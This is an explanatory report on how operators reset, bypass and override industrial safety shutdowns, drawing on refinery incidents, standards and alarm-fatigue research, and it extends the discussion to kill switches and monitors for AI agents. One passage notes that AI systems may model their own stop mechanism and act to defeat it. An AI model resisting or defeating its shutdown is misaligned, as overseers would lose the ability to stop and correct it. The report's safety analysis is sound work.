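# How people reset and override systems after automated safety shutdowns

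## What a safety shutdown is and who restarts the system

A safety shutdown automatically stops a plant, machine or process when instruments detect a dangerous condition. Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and railways depend on these shutdowns. Stock exchanges halt trading on a similar principle, and developers have recently begun adding comparable stops to AI agents. A *safeguard* is the automatic function that detects the danger and triggers the stop without waiting for a person.

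In most of these systems, a person, or sometimes a rule, has to decide whether the system may run again after a shutdown. That decision may come before anyone knows the cause, while the standstill is costing money. If the operator restarts the system with the fault still in place, the danger returns, so the protection a shutdown gives depends on the restart decision. This report therefore examines what people do when they can reset a stopped system.

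### One furnace trip, from start to finish

A refinery furnace burns fuel gas to heat the liquid in its tubes. If the gas fails, the flames go out, and when the gas returns it can flow unlit into the hot firebox and explode. This happened at a Cape Town refinery on 3 May 2018. According to *Contained Deflagration*, an incident summary from the South African Petroleum Industry Association (SAPIA), a power failure had upset the unit, and the controller on one furnace's fuel gas closed its valve, putting out the main flames. The controller later reopened the valve, and at 12:57 the gas exploded inside the furnace, damaging its floor, burners and air ducts. Nobody was hurt. A company instruction required a shutdown on low fuel-gas pressure, but the refinery had not yet installed one on this furnace.

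Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis, described what happens when a furnace has such a shutdown in a podcast on the process industry's main safety standard. The furnace in his example shuts down on high gas pressure instead of low, but the sequence is much the same.

The first step is *detection*, when a sensor reads a pressure beyond the set limit. The next is the *trip*, when the safeguard stops the system or puts it in a safe state. Here it closes two shutoff valves in the gas line and opens a bleed valve. The shutoff valves then have to stay closed. In Marszal's example, closing them makes the measured pressure fall, so a system that only followed the reading would reopen the valves, close them when the pressure rose, and keep feeding gas into the furnace in bursts. A *latch* is logic that prevents this by keeping a tripped system stopped even after the triggering signal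 has gone.

People carry out the *diagnosis*. Operators in the control room and out on the plant try to establish whether the pressure really went out of range, and why. Sometimes the shutdown is a *spurious trip*, which happens without any real danger and may be caused by just a failed sensor. Marszal describes a flurry of activity at this stage, because the plant is losing production, or will unless somebody restarts the heater quickly.

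Before operators relight the burners, it is good practice to purge the firebox by blowing air or steam through it for a set time to clear leftover gas. Marszal admits that some operators skip this. They should also confirm that the gas valves are closed and, before opening them, that the supply pressure is above the low-pressure limit. A *permissive* is a condition like these that must be true before the control logic allows a reset or restart.

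The *reset* releases the latch so that the system can be restarted, and the *restart* sets it running again. In oil refineries, for example, a control-room operator resets a pump's logic on a screen, but the pump stays off until a second operator walks out to it and presses the run button. On an automated furnace, a single button marked "start" may do both jobs.

People can get hurt when resetting a system also starts it by accident. SAPIA's *Tar Furnace* covers a gas-fired heater that tripped in 2021 when its flame scanner detected no flame. The written procedure allowed operators to open the fuel valve to between 24 and 28 percent for a start. The operators reset the heater intending only to prepare for a start, but the valve immediately returned to its earlier position of 45 percent and let in gas. The excess gas ignited, the explosion doors opened and flames burned outside the heater.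 The operators had also grown used to nuisance alarms from that scanner.

At any point in this cycle, someone may use a *bypass*, which temporarily disables a safeguard so that it cannot trip. Some plants have valves with a reset handle that an operator must lift by hand, and Marszal knows of people who bent a coat hanger to hold the handle up permanently. ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, describes a worse case. A night-shift foreman had failed nine times to light a boiler. On the tenth attempt, he disabled the flame detection on two burners, so that a missing flame would no longer send the boiler back to its ventilation phase. He then started the third burner, which ignited an estimated 90 cubic metres of propane.

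An *override* is a person's decision to go ahead despite one particular warning or block. It is narrower than a bypass because the safeguard remains in place for the next danger, whereas a bypass removes that protection while it lasts. Plant staff often use the two words loosely, and the Cape Town refinery had one form for both.

A bad restart can be a *rubber-stamp reset*, in which an operator presses the button without checking why the system stopped. If most trips at a plant are spurious, these resets will usually turn out fine, which makes them hard to notice.

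It is uncertain how much more dangerous a restart is than normal operation. The CSB, the American agency that investigates chemical accidents, repeats an industry estimate that incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation. That estimate comes from a 1995 guideline, which cites a 1992 review of large property losses. The agency also cites a 2010 study in which startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events accounted for half of refining incidents. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American chemical engineers' institute, reports that only three of the 38 major incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998 occurred during the startup of continuous equipment, though those three killed 22 people. These counts measure different things, and none of them separates restarts after a safety shutdown from planned startups.

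The reasons to expect danger during a restart are fairly solid. AIChE lists valves in the wrong position, vague instructions, crews with little practice at starting up, long hours during the shutdown and pressure to get the plant running again. *Furnace Explosion* (2021), a one-page lesson from the European Process Safety Centre (EPSC), describes an accident that involved several of these hazards. After a furnace trip, the gas valve closed very slowly and gas collected in the firebox. Operators worked the gas valves locally, which bypassed the system that would have enforced a purge, and tried to relight the burners with a torch. The third attempt killed two people.

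### The parts of a safety instrumented system

The furnace's safeguard is a *safety instrumented system*, the usual form of automatic protection in the process industries. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, divides such a system into three parts. Sensors measure the condition of the plant. A logic solver, typically a programmable controller, compares the measurement with a limit and issues a command. The final element, such as a valve or a motor switch, carries out the command. Lundteigen gives the example of a pressure tank with two limits. At the lower limit, an operator gets an alarm, and at the higher one, the system trips and a shutdown valve closes.

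The shutdown command is often an "off" signal. Engineers hold the valve open with power or air and let a spring close it, so that a cut cable or a dead power supply also stops the plant. They accept some needless stops in order to have fewer missed ones. The 2003 edition of the industry's standard, IEC 61511, gives "spurious trip failure" as another name for a "safe failure" (IEC, 2003). The word "safe" fits the equipment better than the people, because each such failure sends them into another startup. Spurious trips also lower the *positive predictive value* of the system's trips, which is the share that respond to a real danger.

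The current edition, IEC (2017), covers every component from sensor to final element, requires designers to take human factors into account, and includes a rule on holding the safe state until a reset. It places no direct requirements on the individual operator, leaving the judgement about when to reset to the plant's own procedures and training. *Control systems*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, calls for written operating instructions for trips and for plants to authorise, record and review any override of a protection system.

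### Alarm, overridable block and halt

People use the terms "stop" and "safety alert" for mechanisms that differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

An *alarm* only informs the operator, and if nobody responds, the system keeps running towards the danger. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* makes the operator's response a required part of any alarm that a plant counts as protection against a major accident. The alarm can then be no more reliable as protection than the operator's response. According to HSE's guidance on control systems, designers typically assume that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best.

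An *overridable block* stops one action while everything else carries on, and the person can usually override it with a click. A *halt* stops the whole system until a person or a rule releases it. During a halt, doing nothing is safe, at least for a while, and the danger is in restarting too soon. An industrial trip is a halt, and HSE advises that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification.

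Hospital examples are mostly alarms and blocks that staff can override. Bedside monitors sound alarms, and drug-ordering software shows doctors warnings. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) reports that clinicians override the vast majority of these warnings. *Alarm fatigue* is a fall in people's response after many alarms or alerts that needed no action. The evidence for it comes mainly from these two forms. It may well also affect people who reset halted systems, but that needs separate evidence.

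Some hospital software has a *hard stop*, a block that the user cannot dismiss alone. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains that a doctor who meets one may have to consult a pharmacist or specialist before going on, while a *soft stop* usually needs only an acknowledgement. Other sources use the terms differently. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* says a soft stop may require the doctor to type a reason. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* counts any alert that demands a response before the prescriber can move on as a hard stop. The same pop-up could therefore count as soft in one study and hard in another, so a result about hard stops means little unless the reader knows whether a second person had to agree.

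The stricter kind of hard stop in a hospital is fairly close to a shutdown, but it blocks only one order for one patient while the ward keeps working. When a refinery furnace trips, the crew loses the furnace's output and has to restart the equipment safely. Hospital studies are therefore useful for understanding how people click through warnings, but they are a poor guide to how people restart a stopped plant.

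In financial markets, a *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading when prices move past a set limit, and individual traders cannot override it. Trading commonly resumes after a fixed waiting time, so these cases are more useful for studying the design of restart rules than an operator's judgement. The checks that banks run on single orders are often overridable blocks, so the trader's judgement matters more there.

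### AI agents and their kill switches

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own, such as editing files, running code, sending messages or spending money. An *agent kill switch* is an automatic or manual mechanism that stops the agent from taking further actions. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) compare these switches with the safety instrumented systems of refineries and chemical plants.

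AI agents come with a mixture of blocks and halts. In the blog post *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, the technologist Hemingway (2026) tests an outright stop, a spending limit, a pause that waits for human approval and a breaker for agents caught in a loop. The outright stop resembles a furnace trip. The approval pause is more like a drug-order warning, since one person can let the action proceed, and it is probably the form that ordinary users meet most often. Studies of hospital alerts are therefore relevant to the approval pause, and industrial restarts are relevant to the outright stop.

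Closing the gas valves puts a furnace in a state that engineers worked out in advance, but an agent stopped halfway through a task may leave half-finished changes behind, and some of its earlier actions may be irreversible. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing its effects where necessary. Diagnosis after a stop has to cover both why the agent stopped and what it had already done.

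The other weak point is the AI agent itself. In a refinery, people defeat the safeguards, with coat hangers or with paperwork. *The Law of Stop* (2026) distinguishes AI systems from ordinary engineered systems by their capacity to model their own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. Industrial experience can teach us a good deal about the people who reset systems, but it offers no precedent for equipment that acts against its own safeguards.

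Public debate has so far focused on stopping AI systems. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, September 2026) reported on experts considering what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it. A month later, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) criticised current American proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Settling both questions would not determine who may restart a stopped agent or what that person must check first.

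## How a shutdown is held and released

In process plants, engineers build part of the restart decision into the control logic. The logic keeps the equipment stopped until certain readings are acceptable, and a person usually then has to act before it restarts. Engineers have to choose who that person is, where they stand and how much one button press starts.

### From trip to restart

The table follows a furnace that trips on high fuel-gas pressure, in a version where the reset and the start are separate commands.

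| Stage | Gas pressure | Latch | Fuel valves | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | In range | Clear | Open | The pressure rises past the limit |
| Trip | Too high | Set | Closed | The pressure falls, because the valves have closed |
| Held | In range | Set | Closed | Operators look for the cause and purge the firebox |
| Ready | In range, all permissives true | Set | Closed | An operator presses reset |
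| Reset | In range | Clear | Closed | An operator gives the start command |
| Restart | In range | Clear | Open | The crew lights the burners |

The pressure is in range in both the first and third rows, but the valves are open in one and closed in the other because of the latch. In software, a latch is a single stored value that the trip signal sets and only a reset clears. In Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?*, Luis Garcia of Siemens calls this a "stored" effect, as opposed to a "normal" effect, which ends as soon as its cause does.

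Permissives, the conditions that must be met before a reset will work, do not latch. HSE notes that interlocks, which block actions that might start a hazard, are inherently self-resetting. If the purge air fails while the crew is preparing to reset the system, the permissive turns false and the reset button has no effect until the air returns.

Some permissives depend on time and order. A purge is complete once enough air has swept through the firebox, so at a constant air flow the logic only has to run a timer. But a purge needs much more air than good combustion does. Garcia notes that the air flow therefore has to drop before anyone lights the pilot flame, and the logic must allow the lower flow at that stage without aborting the start.

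Many plants combine the steps in the last two rows of the table. According to Marszal in the Kenexis podcast, the most common reset for a valve is a button on the control-room screen that opens the valve when pressed. On a furnace lit by hand, an outside operator still has to open another valve at the burner. Without a second step like this, a reset can itself be dangerous, as in the 2021 tar heater fire, where the reset alone let in the gas.

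### What the standard and EU law require

IEC 61511 covers the latch in one sentence, clause 11.2.7. After a trip, the safety system must keep the process safely stopped "until a reset has been initiated", unless the plant's safety requirements specification makes an exception. In that specification, the plant's engineers set out what each safeguard must do. The clause doesn't specify who resets the system, from where or after what checks. Marszal interprets it to mean that the designer must fit a manual reset if the specification doesn't mention resets. He adds that bad specifications outnumber good ones, and he advises plants not to leave the matter to equipment vendors.

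IEC (2003), in the guidance volume to the standard's first edition, explains that the clause is meant to prevent a safety system from restarting the process by itself as soon as the trip condition goes away. It recommends that engineers analyse the reset of each safety function separately and normally require a manual action to restart.

Machinery law is stricter because it separates the reset from the restart, most clearly for emergency stops, the buttons people press when they see danger. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires the stop command to last until someone deliberately disengages the device, and disengaging it may "only permit restarting". Releasing the button therefore cannot set the machine moving while a colleague is reaching into it.

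Marszal describes spring-return stop buttons. Pressing one usually breaks a circuit, and letting go closes it again. Unless a latch holds the shutdown, the equipment could start up as soon as the person lets go. Marszal prefers a two-position switch, which stays where someone puts it.

The regulation also requires that, after any other stop, someone deliberately operate a control to restart the machine. A machine must not start unexpectedly when power returns. In automatic mode, however, it may restart without anyone's intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. This exception is broad and leaves manufacturers to judge when an automatic restart is safe.

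The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the current Machinery Directive. The original text gave 14 January, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) corrected the date. An EU law on AI that took effect in July 2026 amended the regulation but did not change the date, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The amendment makes the regulation the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

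### Choosing what to reset, and from where

In most cases, Marszal advises against having one reset button for a whole unit, because plants start up in stages. In his example, a runaway reaction in a reactor has opened a valve to release the pressure. The operators first close that valve, then start a pump to get liquid flowing, and only then light the heater. A single button that moved ten valves at once would skip this order, so plants usually give each valve its own reset.

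Separate resets give operators more chances to press the buttons in the wrong order. The European Union requires machines to have devices that enforce the starting order wherever safety depends on it. In process plants, an automated sequence can enforce the order, which makes the most sense for equipment such as furnaces, where the steps are always the same.

The reset can be in the control room or out on the plant. A common field reset is a handle on the solenoid valve, the small electrical valve that controls the air supply to a shutoff valve. Operators lift the handle by hand, and some workers prop it up with a coat hanger. The handle needs no programming, and it forces an operator to go and look at the equipment before restarting it.

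Sending an operator to the equipment is also the main drawback of a field reset, because the equipment may be in an unknown condition. Companies began moving people away from hazardous equipment after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, and Marszal describes control rooms half a mile or a mile from the plant. The reset handle may also be hard to reach or too stiff to move.

Marszal also describes an ice storm at an Ohio chemical plant that used these handles throughout. Freezing rain coated the handles and froze them in the running position. The storm then cut the power, which stopped the pumps while the fired heaters kept running. The safety system had backup power and sent its shutdown commands, but the shutoff valves could not close. Operators brought the plant to a safe state with the ordinary control valves, and the company soon started a project to remove all the handles.

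Marszal doesn't name the plant or give a date, so the details are hard to check, but the design fault is clear enough. The reset handle was part of the same mechanism that had to move for a trip, so anything that jammed the handle also disabled the safeguard. The ice jammed the handles on every valve at once. A reset on a control-room screen avoids this failure because the solenoid valve can drop out freely whatever happens to the button.

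An operator who resets equipment from a control room may not be able to see it. For machines, the EU regulation requires either that the operator can make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the controls prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts and leave people enough time to get clear.

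Marszal attributes the two-step restart of refinery pumps, first in the control room and then at the pump, mostly to cost. A refinery runs for four to seven years between shutdowns, so few companies would pay to automate a pump that starts about once every five years. The manual step also puts a person next to the pump when it starts, but that person may rarely have done it before.

### When a safeguard should reset itself

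A manual reset relies on the safe state staying safe for as long as people need. Marszal's best example of an exception is an electrolyser, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen on either side of a membrane. If the pressure on the hydrogen side is too high, hydrogen can cross the membrane and form an explosive mixture with the oxygen. The safeguard therefore vents the hydrogen into the open air.

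If the vent stays open too long, the pressure inside drops and air flows back in. The oxygen in that air mixes with the remaining hydrogen, and the electrolyser is again at risk of exploding. Marszal therefore recommends closing the vent automatically instead of relying on an operator to close it in time.

Marszal says a person should reset the valve or other device if it can stay in its safe position indefinitely without creating a new hazard. Otherwise, the engineers should consider an automatic reset or define the safe state differently. For the electrolyser, they could define it as the vent opening, letting the pressure fall and closing again. Marszal thinks such cases are rare, but his guesses range from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

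Engineers can automate closing the vent, which prevents the second hazard, and still leave the decision to restart the electrolyser to a person. The case for an automatic reset therefore gives little support to restarting a whole process without anyone's approval. Stock exchanges reopen on a timer, but for different reasons.

### Start-up bypasses and the timers that end them

Normally the logic should block a reset while the dangerous condition persists. For some safeguards, this would make a restart impossible. Too little flow can wreck a pump, and some liquids can heat up inside it until they decompose explosively, so many pumps trip on low flow. But a stopped pump has no flow, so if the trip held for as long as the flow was low, nobody could restart the pump.

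The crew therefore needs a *start-up bypass*, which suspends one trip until the process reaches its normal range. An operator can switch it on and off by hand, but may forget the second step. Marszal recommends a version that he calls "auto bypass, auto rearm":

1. Low flow trips the pump. The stop signal lasts between about ten seconds and a minute, then ends even though there is still no flow.
2. The low-flow trip is now in bypass. The pump stays off until an operator presses its start button.
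3. Pressing the button starts a timer. If the flow has not reached its normal level when the time runs out, the system stops the pump again.
4. If the flow stays above that level for a set period, such as five to ten seconds, the system rearms the trip.

The pump runs without low-flow protection only until step 3 or step 4 ends the bypass, so no one has to remember to restore the trip. But nothing in the sequence keeps the pump off for an investigation, and an operator can try again less than a minute after the pump stops.

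A start-up bypass can also apply to only some shutdown conditions. Without a bypass, the crew could never light a burner, because its flame sensor would detect no flame and keep the gas valves shut. Garcia's solution lets the operator override a missing main flame for a limited time, but not a missing pilot flame, so gas can reach the burner only when the pilot is lit to ignite it.

His longer example is a dryer that removes moisture from a hydrocarbon gas by passing it through absorbent granules. The process gives off heat, so a temperature below 110°F suggests the granules are saturated. The dryer trips if four of its six temperature sensors fall below that limit. The dryer is still cool at start-up, so under the written procedure operators bypass all six sensors and open the valves by hand. They raise the flow in steps and restore each sensor once its temperature has been stable above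 the limit for 20 seconds. If they have not finished within ten minutes, they must shut the dryer down.

In the automated version, an operator presses one button and raises the flow. The logic restores the protection once the temperatures are high enough, or shuts the dryer down if that hasn't happened within ten minutes. The biggest gain is probably that operators no longer have to decide whether to give up in the middle of a difficult start, with the plant waiting for the gas. Garcia considers this the hardest decision they face.

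Garcia's employer sells software for this kind of logic, and his article recommends it. Marszal also favours automation, but in another Kenexis episode he warns that special operating modes make design errors more likely. Garcia admits that operating staff know best how a start-up goes but are hard to involve while engineers are writing the software. Neither gives failure rates for the two methods. Still, a timer seems the better choice for a routine start-up, because a forgotten bypass gives no sign of trouble until the plant needs the trip it disabled.

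Manual bypasses are still needed for repairs and tests, and some plants also use them for start-ups. The first edition of the standard required designers to minimise the need for bypasses on a running unit and to protect bypass switches with key locks or passwords. IEC also suggested showing operators which functions were in bypass. Instrumentation Tools, a website for control engineers, quotes later rules that let a plant keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis finds that other measures reduce the risk enough. They also require that operators know the maximum time allowed, that someone authorise and log each bypass, and that alarms and manual shutdown controls keep working.

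The same rules restrict *forcing*, which means setting a signal inside the controller to a fixed value. Yet Instrumentation Tools reports that plants usually use forcing for start-up overrides. It recommends building the override into the logic instead, which leaves a better record of what people did.

Bypasses can also stay on longer than needed when equipment fails. Operators typically request them on a screen connected to the safety system by a data link, and if the link breaks, they can't cancel a bypass from that screen. Kenexis recommends a key switch wired directly to the safety system. Turning it to "normal" removes every bypass, even with the link down. The company also generally allows bypasses only on sensor inputs, so nobody can override the shutdown command itself.

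Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes a procedure at Total's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, that relies more on people. Its "permissive bypass" lets operators reset a tripped system while some readings are still out of range. They must remove the bypass as soon as the readings are stable. Other bypasses may last up to 60 hours before someone has to authorise an extension.

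The refinery does not require its usual risk assessment form for a permissive bypass, on the grounds that the system has already tripped and start-up procedures bring closer monitoring. This is reasonable while the equipment is stopped, but less convincing once the equipment starts moving, because the crew is busy and the trip is still suspended.

### What the logic cannot check

A permissive compares a reading with a limit, and a reading can return to normal while the fault remains. In Marszal's furnace, closing the valves lowers the measured pressure regardless of what raised it. If a broken regulator further up the gas line caused the trip, the high-pressure reading would clear almost at once, with the regulator still broken. A loose sensor wire that happened to make contact again would also return the reading to normal.

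Engineers can add more permissives, such as a check on the gas supply before the valves open. Each one rules out another known danger, but none can show that anyone has found the cause of the shutdown. Software could also require the operator to type in a reason or get a second signature. It could confirm that the operator had done so, but not that the reason was right.

A missing warning is also weak evidence that a system is safe. Marszal imagines an operator who opens a reactor because a red warning light is off, when the bulb has burned out. A lamp test would reveal the burned-out bulb, but only if someone thinks to use it.

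Procedures can require checks that the safety logic cannot make. At Port Arthur, staff may not assume that an instrument is faulty just because it has been unreliable before. They must confirm the fault from other signs before they bypass the instrument, and they may never use a bypass during an upset whose cause is unknown. These rules apply to upsets that could lead to a trip. For the permissive bypass, which operators use after a trip, Deshpande describes a requirement for stable readings but none for a known cause. Clause 11.2.7 does not require a known cause either, so a safety system that waits for a reset complies even if the operator who presses the button does not know why the furnace stopped.

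## How false alarms weaken the response to real ones

Operators who do not know why a furnace stopped judge how likely the danger is to be real mostly from earlier safety shutdowns. If nearly all of those were false alarms, operators can reasonably expect another, but they will also expect a false alarm when the danger is real.

### How often a trip is real

The positive predictive value of a safeguard's trips depends on three numbers. The *base rate* is the share of cases that are really dangerous. The *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases that the safeguard catches, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases in which it trips anyway. Dividing the real trips by all trips gives:

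Positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 sessions of an AI agent, and 0.1 percent of them are harmful. The monitor stops 90 percent of the harmful sessions and, by mistake, 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
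| Left running | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The monitor classifies 99 percent of sessions correctly, yet only 9 of its 109 stops, or 8 percent, respond to a real danger. Harmless sessions are so common that the 1 percent it wrongly stops far outnumber the harmful ones. Catching every harmful session would raise the share of correct stops only to 9 percent, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent.

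A larger share of the same monitor's stops would be justified where harm was more common. If 1 percent of sessions were harmful, 48 percent of its stops would be justified. A developer who tested it on sessions of which half were harmful would measure 99 percent, which could badly mislead the people who later review its stops.

A plant safeguard operates continuously, so engineers count events per year instead of cases. Suppose a furnace has 0.1 real demands a year, meaning dangerous conditions that require a trip, and 0.5 spurious trips. If the safeguard catches nearly every real demand, the furnace trips about 0.6 times a year, and about one trip in six is real. An operator who works there for five years has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing a real trip. The one-in-six odds apply when the crew knows nothing else about the trip, and a second trip soon after a reset would change them.

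### How people respond to unreliable alarms

The *cry-wolf effect*, which Breznitz described in 1984, is a slower or missing response to alarms after many false ones. Later experiments measured how unreliable an alarm has to be before this happens. In one by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly if at least 39 percent of alarms were true but much more slowly if 25 percent were, according to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014).

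In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none.

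Probability matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. If 25 percent of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random quarter of all alarms makes the right choice 62.5 percent of the time. Someone who ignores every alarm would be right 75 percent of the time but would miss every real danger.

Whether to respond to an alarm should therefore depend on how harmful each mistake would be. Investigating is worthwhile if the positive predictive value, multiplied by the harm of missing a danger, exceeds the chance that the alarm is false, multiplied by the harm of a needless investigation. For the agent monitor, missing a danger would have to be more than 11 times as harmful as a needless investigation. For the furnace, it would have to be more than five times as harmful, and an explosion almost certainly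 is. A low positive predictive value is therefore a weak reason to reset a system in a hazardous plant without investigating.

People seem to match probabilities by intuition, predicting each outcome about as often as it occurs. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, found that people do this even with money at stake and no pattern to find. Once the researchers described the strategy of always choosing the likelier outcome, many participants agreed it was better, so a clear rule might change what people do.

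Manzey and colleagues found less probability matching among 56 students running a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers of faulty product, and the students had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass. In every group, the alarm caught 80 percent of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of the good ones. The researchers varied the alarm's positive predictive value from 10 to 90 percent by changing only how many containers were faulty. They told the students the true figures after a practice round.

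By the second block of 100 containers, students in the 10 percent group responded to only about 16 percent of alarms, while those in the 70 and 90 percent groups responded to almost all of them. Many individual students did not show the probability matching that these averages suggest. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to practically all. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so ignoring alarms earned the most points when most were false.

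Manzey and colleagues suggest automating the response where people cannot check an alarm and more than half of the alarms are real, since people would respond to nearly all of them anyway. An industrial trip automates the first response, and the operator's judgement comes in later, at the reset.

### What changes when people can check

In a second experiment, 80 students could open a display that showed whether a flagged container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their other task. Even so, the group for whom 90 percent of alarms were false checked most of its alarms, and nobody in that group ignored nearly all of them. The group made the right decision on 98 percent of its alarms.

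The checks reduced the students' output in the other task. Students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed an average of 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. A third experiment, with 60 students, lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, but this reduced checking only slightly.

Adding another task made a bigger difference, even though the checking display was still available. In the fourth experiment, also with 60 students, those in the 10 percent group again ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90 percent.

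Diagnosing a trip is a similar kind of check, so crews will probably look for the cause if that is easy and they have time. They don't face the five-second deadline once the process has stopped, but a real diagnosis can take hours, and they also have a restart to prepare. None of these experiments tested a process that stayed stopped until someone reset it.

Air traffic controllers can also check their alerts against the radar picture. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts of possible conflicts between aircraft at five American facilities. They judged 47 percent of the alerts false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. This is good evidence that false alarms need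 not weaken responses to real ones at work, at least when about half the alerts are true and experts are already watching the traffic.

### Missing a rare danger during a check

The display in the Manzey experiments always showed the right answer, but someone inspecting a furnace or reading an agent's log may look at the evidence and still miss it. People are more likely to miss things that rarely turn up, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

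In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, people missed 30 percent of the targets, up from 7 percent.

Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found the same problem in millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening. Players spotted only 27 percent of items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that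 found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but they were still about as good at telling targets from other objects. The shift in how much evidence they wanted was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the estimate.

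The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Crews get much the same feedback when they find out after each trip that it was spurious, and this may make them slower to accept that the next trip is real.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on attention. Sixty participants each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. A T appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The researchers gave no feedback on accuracy, so both explanations could be right under different conditions.

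The tendency to miss rare targets has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and these also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting test cases among the real ones worked no better than having two people read each image. Finding a stuck valve is very different from the laboratory task of finding a letter T, so the size of the effect in plants is unknown. Still, after a long run of spurious trips, people will probably place too much confidence in a check that finds nothing.

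### Three reasons people ignore alarms

People may ignore an alarm because they reasonably discount it, noticing it but judging it unlikely to be real. They may also be habituated, with their reaction so dulled by repetition that they barely notice the alarm. Or they may be overloaded and would respond if they had less to do.

The experiments by Manzey and colleagues mostly point to discounting. When students could check the alarms, they did, so the students who ignored similar alarms in the first experiment had probably noticed them and decided not to act. The number of alarms doesn't explain why they ignored them. The 10 percent group ignored the most alarms but received the fewest, about 42 per 100 containers given the alarm's error rates, compared with about 73 for the 90 percent group.

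Telling people to take alarms seriously is unlikely to stop them from discounting alarms for long, because they keep finding that most are false. It makes more sense to improve the alarm or give people a quick way to check it. When people cannot check an alarm and missing a real danger could be disastrous, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots must do with collision warnings. They also suggest alarms that indicate how likely the danger is.

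The evidence for habituation is harder to interpret. PSNet attributes alarm fatigue among clinicians mainly to the number of alerts, and reports that the fatigue grows with exposure. But most of those alerts are also unimportant, so clinicians may have sensible reasons to ignore them. High override rates in hospitals therefore cannot show whether clinicians have become habituated. A better test would keep the share of true alarms constant and vary only the number of alarms each person receives.

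In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first, the opposite of what habituation would cause. But each block lasted only about 13 minutes, and years on a hospital ward could have a different effect. If habituation is the problem, the remedy is to repeat alarms less often and make the serious ones stand out. PSNet suggests grading alerts by severity and interrupting people only for the severe ones. A new sound might restore a response lost to habituation, but it would do little for an alarm that people have good reason to distrust.

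The best evidence for overload is the fourth experiment, where an extra task was enough to bring back the cry-wolf effect. False alarms can also add to people's workload. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, studied a conflict-alert system in which experts judged 99.9 percent of alerts to be false. Of the 26 controllers they surveyed, 19 reported a higher workload and 10 said they were less aware of the traffic situation. Overloaded people need fewer competing tasks or more colleagues, and a more accurate alarm helps only if it also reduces their work.

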